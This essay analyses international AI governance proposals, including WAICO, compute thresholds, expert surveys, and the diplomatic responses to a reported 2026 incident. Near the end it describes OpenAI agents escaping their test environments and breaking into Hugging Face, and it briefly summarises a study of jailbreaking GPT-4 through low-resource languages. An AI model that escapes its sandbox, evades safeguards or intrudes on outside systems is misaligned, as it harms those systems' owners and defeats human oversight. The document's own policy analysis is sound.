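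WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states. WAICO also aims to widen access to AI and promote safe and ethical systems. Chinese President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South in a speech reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said every nation needed a seat at the table.

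Shortly before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other AI agreements and bodies. They scored each for its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted its scores for rights and safety. They also gave each up to five points for organisation, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table gives six of their results.

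| Body or agreement | Who can join | Orientation (positive means sovereignty and development) | Organisation (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN panel and dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| OECD principles | States with sufficient capability | −1.0 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | States that share its values | −1.5 | 4 |
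| EU AI Act | States in the region | −2.0 | 5 |

Six of the eight Western-led bodies and agreements in the full comparison scored zero for attention to the global gap in AI, which supports the idea that WAICO meets a demand Western governments have neglected. But Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored WAICO on its founders' promises, which are usually broader than the negotiated law they used to score several of the others. Their index also treats rights and development as opposites, although a poor country may well want both. Georgia, for example, has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe convention.

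The July agreement gave WAICO a legal basis and a list of members. In late 2026 it was still unclear whether enough of them had ratified the agreement for it to take effect, so WAICO has no record to judge yet. Roberts and colleagues warned in 2024 that new institutions could fragment AI governance further. If WAICO's standards diverge from those of ISO and IEC, companies in poorer countries may have to meet both.

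### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

Roberts and colleagues accuse large technology companies of shifting attention from the harms their products already cause to more speculative ones, and think this shaped Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. If they are right, institutions focused on catastrophic risks could draw attention and money away from people already harmed, such as the Dutch parents.

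In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether this happens in public opinion, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias and misinformation, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. All groups were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

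These experiments are good evidence against a simple trade-off between people's concerns, at least after they read a few headlines. They didn't test the effects of years of coverage or how ministers divide a budget. Government offices have limited staff, so they may still have to choose between problems that voters can worry about at the same time.

The evidence from governments is mixed. The £80 million programme for Africa was announced at the same summit that Roberts and colleagues criticise, so concern about extreme risks did not prevent spending on access. But in February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias, so that it could concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime. Fear of misuse, more than fear of extinction, seems to have crowded out work on bias.

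### Does wider access help attackers?

People who want to spread AI and people who want to restrict it may still agree on a programme, depending largely on what it shares.

| What a programme shares | What people could gain | How someone could misuse it | Remaining control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and text in local languages | Translation, voice services | Surveillance, more convincing scams | Very little after publication |
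| Use of a model on the developer's machines | Tutoring, medical and legal information | Requests for help with an attack | The developer can monitor use and close accounts |
| Time at a shared computing centre | Locally adapted models | Removing a model's safeguards | The centre can check users and their work |
| A frontier model's weights | Independence from foreign suppliers | The same, without supervision | None over copies |

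Most of the capacity-building that poorer countries lack is near the top of this table, where it adds little danger. The conflict is sharpest over frontier model weights, because a developer can't take them back once they are shared. Supporting open-source AI is one of WAICO's main functions, and it could bring this conflict into the organisation if members share very capable models.

Some kinds of access make misuse harder. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try several of these languages got a harmful answer to 79 per cent of the requests, compared with about 1 per cent in English. Developers have since improved their models, but the cause was a shortage of safety training in those languages, which better local data could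 help correct. An attacker anywhere could have used the same trick, so helping Zulu speakers in this way also protects everyone else. Supporters of resilience would add that defenders need capable models too.

### Benefits as the price of participation

A country with no frontier AI developers may see little reason to join a safety agreement. It would have to write reports, train inspectors and perhaps give up cheap models, mainly to reduce a danger that other countries created. If these burdens outweigh the added safety, it will join only if other members offer enough benefits to make up the difference. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of bargain as one reason for leading states to share computing power, access to models or money.

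Nuclear and environmental treaties have used similar bargains. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members help with peaceful nuclear technology. Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer ones replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The fund began with $160 million for three years, and the richer countries agreed to add $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. Both soon did, though the money was probably not their only reason, because the protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it.

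A benefit works as an incentive to join only if members can withhold it from countries that stay out. They can withhold computing time or access to a hosted model, but not a published collection of Swahili recordings, even though publishing such data is one of the cheapest and safest ways to help. Withholding benefits also punishes people for their government's decision, which is hard to defend if the purpose is to reduce inequality.

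Benefits offered to encourage countries to join an agreement can also undermine it. Peaceful nuclear aid contributed to India's 1974 test, and Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Countries that already wanted weapons may have sought more assistance, so the link may not be entirely causal. The risk is still a reason to reward participation with supervised access, training and regulatory support before offering anything a recipient could turn into a dangerous model.

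## What authors fear compared with what they propose

If beliefs about danger determine which institutions people want, people who come to share a fear should also come to share a remedy. Greminger (2026) argued roughly this in a July speech published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, saying that shared perceptions of a threat may be enough for strategic rivals to cooperate and can bring their responses closer together. The speech marked the launch of a report, *The Essential Convergence*, which calls for common definitions of extreme AI risks, minimum safeguards and a way to respond collectively. Published proposals allow a rough test of the idea because most authors name both a danger and a remedy.

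### A rule for comparing proposals

The test compares the risk that an author gives as the main reason for acting with the one or two functions that the author gives the most power or describes in the most detail. If the author doesn't prioritize any one risk, the risk is recorded as "several". A proposal counts as a match if the threat makes at least one of those functions urgent.

| Main fear | Expected functions |
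|---|---|
| Misuse | Control of inputs, monitoring of use, help with resilience |
| Misalignment | Safety research, evaluation, incident reporting; prohibition if the author expects alignment to fail |
| Racing | Verification, joint development |
| Present harms and exclusion | Standards, capacity-building |

Many authors write of "existential risk", which describes how bad an outcome would be but not who or what would cause it. The phrase could cover an engineered pandemic as well as an AI system that nobody can stop. The test counts it as misalignment, which is what most people seem to mean when they use it about superintelligence.

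### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's leaders at the time, published a post called *Governance of superintelligence*. They expected the world to eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers released their models. The authority would deal only with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI system may say, to individual countries. Smaller companies and open-source projects would need no licence or audit. They also suggested that governments could merge the leading projects or that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year.

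*International Governance of Civilian AI*, published by Robert Trager and colleagues in August 2023, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. The organisation would set minimum standards for how a country oversees AI. Each government would write the standards into its own law and enforce them on its own developers, and the organisation would check that it did so. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with any use of AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Certification could depend on applying both restrictions, so a country that ignored either one would lose its certificate.

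Trager and colleagues propose a system for civilian AI, similar to the one used in aviation, to address a broad range of harms. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national aviation authorities, not airlines, and the United States limits new services by airlines from countries whose authorities fall short of ICAO standards. A similar system for AI would spare companies visits from foreign inspectors, who might learn their secrets, but it would depend on honest and competent national regulators.

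Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues were concerned with digital technology more generally. *International AI Institutions* describes their 2023 proposal for an Intergovernmental Panel on Information Technology, a scientific body modelled on the IPCC. The panel would study how search engines, online banking, social media and language models affect society, politics, the economy and nature. It would have enough standing to persuade companies to share important data.

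In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) describe dangers ranging from deepfakes and cyberattacks to loss of control. They cite a rise in documented AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. They are at least as worried that rival groups of countries are writing separate rules. They propose a platform under the United Nations that would coordinate existing bodies, set standards and have some oversight powers. An appendix lists 25 mechanisms, including development funds for poorer countries and emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments.

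Two appeals from 2026 are more urgent in tone. In March, a group from science, civil society and global policy called AGI an existential risk to human civilisation and asked for a special session of the UN General Assembly on it, according to the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026). In September, Robinson and Üzümcü, a former president of Ireland and a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI.

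Robinson and Üzümcü had both already backed a 2025 campaign for binding "red lines", which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. The table takes Robinson and Üzümcü's main function from this campaign. The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN to Establish Binding Global AI* lists some candidate red lines: lethal autonomous weapons, AI systems that replicate themselves, and the use of AI in nuclear command.

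### Matches and misses

| Proposal | Main fear | Functions with most power or detail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | Several | Eight functions, spread over four institutions | Cannot test |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Existential risk from superintelligence | Inspection and testing of the most powerful systems | Match |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Several | Certification of countries, trade restrictions | Cannot test |
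| Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2023 | Present harms | Scientific assessment | Miss |
| Belfield, 2024 | Spread of powerful AI to places without safeguards | Chip controls, inspection | Match |
| Roberts and colleagues, 2024 | Present harms | Coordination of existing bodies | Miss |
| UN advisory body, 2024 | Exclusion from AI and its governance | Scientific panel and policy dialogue, capacity-building | Match |
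| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Racing for dominance, and misuse | Deterrence by sabotage, chip controls | Mixed |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Loss of control | Testing, with power to pause development | Match |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI), 2025 | Misalignment, with no solution in time | Prohibition, inspection | Match |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | Several | Coordination through the UN | Cannot test |
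| Club of Rome letter, 2026 | Existential risk from AGI | Debate in the UN General Assembly | Miss |
| Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026 | Existential risk | Binding red lines | Miss |

Ten of the thirteen proposals clearly prioritize one or two fears. Five of these recommend the institutional functions expected for those fears, and four do not. The tenth, by Hendrycks and colleagues, recommends the expected function for misuse, chip controls, but responds to racing with threats of sabotage instead of verification or joint development.

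Some matches would occur by chance, even if the nine sets of functions were assigned to the nine fears at random, leaving out the mixed case. Five of the nine fears concern misalignment or existential risk, so each of the two proposals centred on testing would have a 5/9 chance of a match. The chance would be 3/9 for capacity-building and 1/9 each for chip controls and prohibition. The expected number of matches is therefore (5 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 1)/9, or about 1.7, well below the five in the table.

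This comparison makes the link look stronger than it is, because Belfield and the MIRI researchers supplied much of the reasoning behind the expected functions, so their proposals were almost certain to match. Without them, three of the seven remaining proposals match, compared with about 1.6 expected by chance. The coding is also open to dispute. Counting coordination as a form of standard-setting would add a match for Roberts and colleagues, while treating OpenAI's "existential risk" as too vague to classify would remove one. Anyone who codes the proposals knowing which functions to expect is also likely to find them.

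Three of the four misses are proposals to study, discuss or coordinate, functions that could be used against almost any feared threat. These functions also tend to come early, because states usually have to debate a danger before they accept inspectors. The people who want a General Assembly session on AGI may therefore want evaluation or a ban later.

The authors whose proposals match their fears are mostly those who describe in detail how the harm would happen. Belfield fears that a developer could move to a country without safeguards, and that description shows where to intervene, while the phrase "existential risk" does not. Governments that agreed only that AI could be catastrophic might therefore converge much less than Greminger hopes.

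### The same fear with different functions

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals made since 2023 for international agreements on AI safety. The proposals were mostly motivated by concern about extreme harm from advanced general-purpose AI, whether through malicious use or loss of control. The review leaves out effects on jobs, the environment and global inequality because the proposals do not directly apply to them. This is some evidence that the functions people propose are linked to the harms they fear, since people who design treaties against catastrophe seldom design them to address unequal access as well.

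Most authors in this group would regulate any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power. They expect to lower the threshold as methods improve, and some would review it every year or even every couple of months. Many of their proposals would let a developer continue only if its model passes tests for dangerous capabilities.

Proposals to regulate AI training differ by a factor of 10,000 on where regulation should start. Miotti and Wasil would begin at 10^21 operations, Tolga Bilge at 10^23, Trager and colleagues at 10^24 and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. A 16-chip cluster, which the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, would take about 17 hours to complete a training run at the lowest threshold and nearly 20 years at the highest.

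They also disagree about what should happen to the most powerful models. Some authors propose a single threshold with a single set of requirements. Miotti and Wasil would let only a multinational consortium train models above 10^24 operations. Bilge would let only a joint safety laboratory train models above 10^23 operations, and would ban all development above 2.5 × 10^25. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would base the limits on judgements of risk instead of computing power. A joint laboratory would take over when the risk was no longer "tolerable", and if it became "unacceptable", all development would stop until adequate controls existed. Authors with much the same fear thus propose inspection, joint development or prohibition, and sometimes combine them.

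Authors also disagree about who has to prove what. Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would make developers show that their models are safe. An article in TIME in favour of the conditional treaty suggests requiring developers to show that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, or one in 50,000, the level accepted for nuclear reactors. If a test is inconclusive, development continues under Righetti's approach and stops under Miotti and Wasil's. Nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate such a small probability for AI, so a strict reading of the TIME standard would probably halt frontier development.

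Authors who consider the same outcome can also propose much weaker institutions. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) discusses worries about superintelligence and autonomous weapons and recommends continuous communication, coordination and ethical norms among countries, developers and professional bodies. Thierer is responding to other people's concerns, so the difference may partly reflect how likely each author thinks a catastrophe is.

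### The same function with different fears

Scientific panels appeal to people with different worries. According to *International AI Institutions*, France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI in 2018, which later became the Global Partnership on AI. Ho and colleagues wanted a commission to assess advanced AI, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues wanted a panel that would also cover social media. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman suggested a panel that would advise governments on questions as basic as what AI is.

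People can agree to create a panel without agreeing on what it should study. They have to settle that disagreement when the panel chooses its topics, because the same experts cannot spend a year on both loss of control and biased hiring. If most members come from one side, the other may stop treating the panel as neutral.

Authors with different fears also converge on chip controls. Belfield wants them to stop frontier development from moving to places without safeguards, Hendrycks and colleagues want them to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, and the MIRI researchers want them to enforce a halt. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes that states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict non-participating countries' access to essential inputs. It is one of 43 works drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history that Hatz (2025) reviewed in *The Nuclear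 Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

The fear still affects how strict the controls are. Belfield would cut off only countries that failed to meet the standards, while the MIRI draft would monitor even fairly small clusters in member countries, because its drafters think one undetected project could be fatal. A table that records only the type of function omits this difference and probably understates how much the fear matters.

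### Authors who changed position

OpenAI's leaders still feared losing control of superintelligence in November 2026, but their proposals had changed since 2023. Their 2023 post suggested slowing frontier development and creating an international authority with inspectors. In 2026, Altman and Brockman kept the idea of slowing development but proposed limits among companies, without an international authority or inspectors. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

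Altman's testimony to the US Senate had already moved in that direction. In May 2023 he recommended a new agency to license the most capable models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Between the two hearings, OpenAI's business had grown enormously, Chinese competitors had come closer to catching up, and Washington had turned against regulation. Any of these could explain why his position changed even though the fear stayed the same.

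Miotti first proposed a single consortium and later an outright ban, which fits the threat model better. People who become more pessimistic about alignment should make the same change, because a consortium is no safer than a company if nobody knows how to control what it builds.

Narayanan and Kapoor became less confident that AI would favour defenders, but they still put resilience first because their case for it also rests on doubt that anyone can stop capabilities from spreading. Changing one belief about a threat may therefore not change what someone wants an institution to do.

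### What surveys add

Surveys can reach people who have never written a proposal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that people could always turn off a misbehaving system and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

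The first group also wanted AGI sooner. This was the survey's closest question to policy, and the answers closely followed beliefs about risk. Respondents who knew more about AI safety concepts were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the link was weak. For one central concept, the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Field also asked respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and their views hardly changed. If experts are this hard to persuade, argument alone may not produce agreement about the threat.

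Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to do so. The survey helps explain why experts start from different threat models, but it contained no questions about international institutions, so it cannot show which functions they would choose.

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics and other specialists in two rounds in 2024, and included questions about international institutions. They used a Policy Delphi, an anonymous survey in several rounds that aims to bring out disagreement as well as consensus. When asked about risks to democratic societies, 55 per cent of first-round respondents were especially concerned about concentration of power, 46 per cent about disinformation and 41 per cent about algorithmic discrimination.

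Their priorities did not simply follow these fears. They ranked transparency, fairness and trustworthiness first among aims for AI governance, followed by safety evaluations of advanced models and regulation of computing power. Competition policy, the most direct remedy for concentrated power, ranked below these. The same 22 people answered both questions, so differences between groups cannot explain the gap, although some respondents may have ranked the measures by what the EU could do.

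Of the experts, 86 per cent considered strong global treaties or governing bodies by 2030 desirable, but only 28 per cent thought them likely. In the second round, cooperation on standards through bodies such as ISO and IEC scored slightly higher than international agreements as the most important forum, and the United Nations scored much lower. With 19 respondents, the narrow lead means little, but the doubts about the UN are clearer. The panel was small and European and had almost no industry members, so its preferences may not be typical even of European experts.

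*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative 2023 survey of about 1,100 US adults. People who saw greater risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning advanced systems. Support for regulation was higher among people who trusted the government and lower among those who trusted AI companies.

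Two equally frightened people may therefore want different things because they trust different organisations. This may also apply to international functions, since someone who fears misaligned AI but distrusts the UN has little reason to want a UN inspectorate. But Bullock and colleagues studied general support for regulation, and a person's support for a ban doesn't show who they would want to enforce it. The survey also measured fear and support at the same time, so it can't show which led to the other.

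### Interests and professions

Commercial interest is one possible explanation for OpenAI's move from a public inspectorate to limits agreed among companies, which would give companies more control over the rules. It explains the 2023 proposal for an inspectorate less well, because inspections would have burdened OpenAI too, although a large company can afford audits more easily than a smaller rival just above the threshold. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) raises a similar concern about Anthropic, arguing that governments should take the company's warning seriously without letting it be used as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with China. A company that gains from a warning may still be right, so its commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence.

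National interest may have influenced the global framework. Most of its contributors come from Chinese institutes and companies, including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, although Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led the work with Zeng, is at Cambridge. Zeng and colleagues criticise export controls, which have hit China hardest, and argue that these controls have failed to stop AI from spreading. But they also recommend that states jointly manage computing power, data, algorithms and chips to reduce misuse and make access fairer. So they accept some control of inputs, as long as chip-making countries do not decide alone. National interest seems to have affected their view of who should control the inputs more than their view of whether the inputs should be controlled.

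Nuclear history suggests why rivals that fear the same danger may still disagree about an institution to control it. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Both countries had reason to fear nuclear war, but the plan would have affected them very differently.

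National interest clearly does not explain every proposal. The MIRI researchers work in the United States but propose an agreement that would end the American lead. O'Keefe would restrict outsiders' access to inputs, as a leading country might want, but would also share the benefits of AI widely.

Professional background predicts some positions better than others. Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees a treaty that bans a whole class of weapons and provides for inspections, so Üzümcü's support for binding AI prohibitions is unsurprising. The September article is about existential risk, although Robinson, as a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, might be expected to put discrimination and exclusion first.

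Volker Türk, who now holds the human rights post, is another exception. In an open letter reported in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he said that voluntary self-regulation was nowhere near enough to address existing harms or to stop advanced AI from getting around human safeguards. A week earlier, he had called for independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Those requests resemble arms control more than traditional human rights work. Türk's fears seem to have led him to propose functions beyond those his job would suggest.

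In Field's survey, safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than academics with the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI system. Their average ratings were 1.3 and 2.9 respectively, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). But fear of AI may lead people to become safety researchers, and the survey included only about ten of them, most from the same fellowship programme, so it can't show how much the work itself changes people's views.

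### Feasibility

People who fear the same catastrophe can propose different functions because they disagree about what states will adopt. Suppose two authors agree that a ban would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 50 percentage points if adopted, and that an incident-reporting system would reduce it by 3. Both give the reporting system a 60 per cent chance of adoption, so its expected benefit is 1.8 points. An author who gives the ban a 2 per cent chance would expect only 1 point from it and prefer the reporting system, while one who gives it a 10 per cent chance would expect 5 points and prefer the ban.

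Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers value computing power partly because governments can detect it, measure it and deny it to others, which helps to explain the preference for thresholds based on it. These qualities make a large training run convenient to regulate whatever the danger, though they aren't what makes it dangerous, so authors with different fears end up with similar rules.

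Someone who shares a common fear but thinks a new agency is unrealistic may never propose one. The 49 proposals in *International AI Institutions* all involve new institutions, while other people would rely on national laws that affect foreign companies, apply existing international law to AI or adapt existing bodies. Maas and Villalobos warn that proposals based on decades-old organisations may underestimate how much world politics has changed. States now often prefer to extend existing rules, and the United States has moved towards non-binding agreements. The table above includes Roberts and colleagues, who prefer existing bodies, but it still over-represents people who think large new institutions are possible.

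### Choosing the threat to suit the institution

Some authors may start with the institution they want and then look for a danger that justifies it. Hatz finds that comparisons with nuclear weapons help to legitimise radical proposals that might otherwise seem unthinkable. Nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about catastrophic risk, while the EU's AI Act and the OECD's principles draw on product safety law and responsible innovation. Anyone who already wants a powerful international agency therefore has a reason to describe AI as a catastrophic danger.

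Robinson's statements are at least consistent with this explanation. According to The Elders, a group of former leaders that Robinson chaired at the time, Robinson called for binding, globally agreed rules after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul because private companies were making decisions without significant checks. Robinson later signed a declaration with Yoshua Bengio, also published by The Elders, asking governments to broaden AI safety to cover social, political and economic effects and giving the UN an essential role. The September 2026 article puts existential risk first. Robinson's reasons vary more than the preference for global rules. But Robinson may hold all these fears, and each could be a good reason for rules that bind every country.

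One European expert in the Delphi study was unusually frank about choosing a threat for its political usefulness, describing talk of safety as "partly reductive" but also as the framework that can make international cooperation possible. Someone who reasons this way may emphasise catastrophic risk in public while worrying more about concentrated power, and the test above would then record the wrong fear.

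Readers can more easily tell whether the fear or the proposal came first when authors explain what would make them change the institution. The UN advisory body thought that greater risks might justify an international agency, and the MIRI researchers would lift their proposed ban if alignment and government controls improved enough. In both cases, the institution's function depends on the danger. The UN platform that Zeng and colleagues propose depends on it much less, because divided and overlapping rules would be a reason to create the platform whichever danger proved greatest.

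## What governments asked for before and after the 2026 loss-of-control incident

Most published proposals address expected dangers. In the summer of 2026, governments had an actual loss of control to respond to, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and, in July, broke into Hugging Face. If the type of threat determines which international functions governments want, they should then have asked for more evaluation, more incident reporting and some limits on development. Anything governments had agreed by the start of July is a fair record of what they wanted before the break-in.

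### Before the breach

In August 2025, a UN General Assembly resolution created both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue is an annual meeting where governments and others exchange experience. Its suggested topics include safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity between countries, human rights and open-source software. The resolution does not single out loss of control, and it excludes military AI. Neither body can test a model, demand an incident report or bind a government. That September, Guterres said the two bodies would connect science with policy, let every country take part and reduce fragmentation (UN News, 2025).

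The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also says that policymakers face a dilemma because they need scientific evidence to govern AI, but it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. The report covers seven areas, including economic effects, security, human rights and child safety. It discusses the control of autonomous systems as one subject among many, and the panel's mandate did not allow it to recommend particular functions. The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 July.

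Loss of control was already a familiar concern at the UN before the 2026 incident. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, an expert listed loss of human control, malicious use and concentration of power as the main risks of AI, according to the UN record. The expert asked for much more research on trustworthy AI and substantial government oversight.

Two meetings that France hosted before the breach are useful to compare with the one it held afterward. The *Statement at Paris Summit re inclusive AI* (2025) mentions safety in a long list with sustainable development, gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection. China signed it, but Britain and the United States refused. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports Britain's objections that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not address national security. The G7 digital ministers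 met in Paris in May 2026, and their declaration opens with innovation, prosperity, competitiveness and the effects of technology on young people.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, the day the UN panel published its brief on the breach, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal with three requests. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, so the leaders evidently had the breach, or others like it, in mind.

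| Addressed to | Request | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access | Evaluation |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Standards, incident reporting, capacity-building |
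| UN member states | Explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | Standards, verification, emergency response |

The Call contains two of the three expected functions, evaluation and incident reporting, but no limits on development. The new institution would come closest to imposing limits, but a model that crossed a threshold would only trigger a meeting of states. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, the developer would have to pause if the risk were unacceptable. The Call also does not say who would choose the thresholds, who would measure the models or what the states could decide at the meeting.

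The request for mandatory testing has a similar gap. The leaders address it to companies, but a company can only promise to test its models. Testing becomes mandatory when a government passes a law, and most of the governments that could pass one for the leading developers did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, points out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed a day later.

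### The Security Council briefing

France, which held the Security Council's presidency in September, convened a meeting on AI on the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four outside speakers named dangers and asked for remedies. The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, and ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

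| Speaker | Dangers named | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN panel | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, loss of control | Licences for frontier AI, proof of safety before training and release, liability insurance, incident reporting |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Loss of control, misuse, concentration of power | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, incident reporting, secure channels for warnings |
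| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Misuse, loss of control | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, verification, common tests, notification of incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Powerful AI in too few hands | Open-source AI, disclosure of incidents with full records of what the agents did |

All four wanted better incident reporting, although they did not all fear the same thing. Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, even warned against fear-based accounts of AI. Incident reporting therefore seems to appeal to people with very different threat models, perhaps because it requires little effort and everyone can learn something from it. Their other requests differ more, and some would suit the speaker's business. For example, Delangue asked for wider use of open models, which his company hosts.

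Bengio named the same three dangers that the Council had heard about in 2025, but the requests had become much more demanding. The earlier call was for research and oversight. Bengio wanted developers to prove to independent experts that a system was safe before they trained it. The breach had made one of the dangers look nearer, and Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", which may explain the stricter request.

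The governments that spoke after the experts disagreed mainly about who should act. According to the Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), France wanted common rules within the UN and a global governance mechanism. China called for unity and for equal attention to development and security. Russia said that the first task was to keep AI under human control, but that each state should choose its own controls. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

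### The Paris declaration

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, ten companies and four civil-society groups. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part.

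The signatories made three commitments. The first was to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The framework would focus on loss of control and on misuse, especially for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

Under the second commitment, companies would comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and accept independent evaluation. They also promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognised a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

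The third commitment concerns warnings. The signatories recognised the value of classifying incidents the same way and promptly sharing information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and early signs of serious harm. Governments would also give whistleblowers confidential channels.

Evaluation and incident reporting are again prominent, and some details closely match the breach, in which OpenAI's agents caused harm before any customer had them. For example, a promise to be able to shut down models during training suggests that governments were worried about more than what customers do with finished products.

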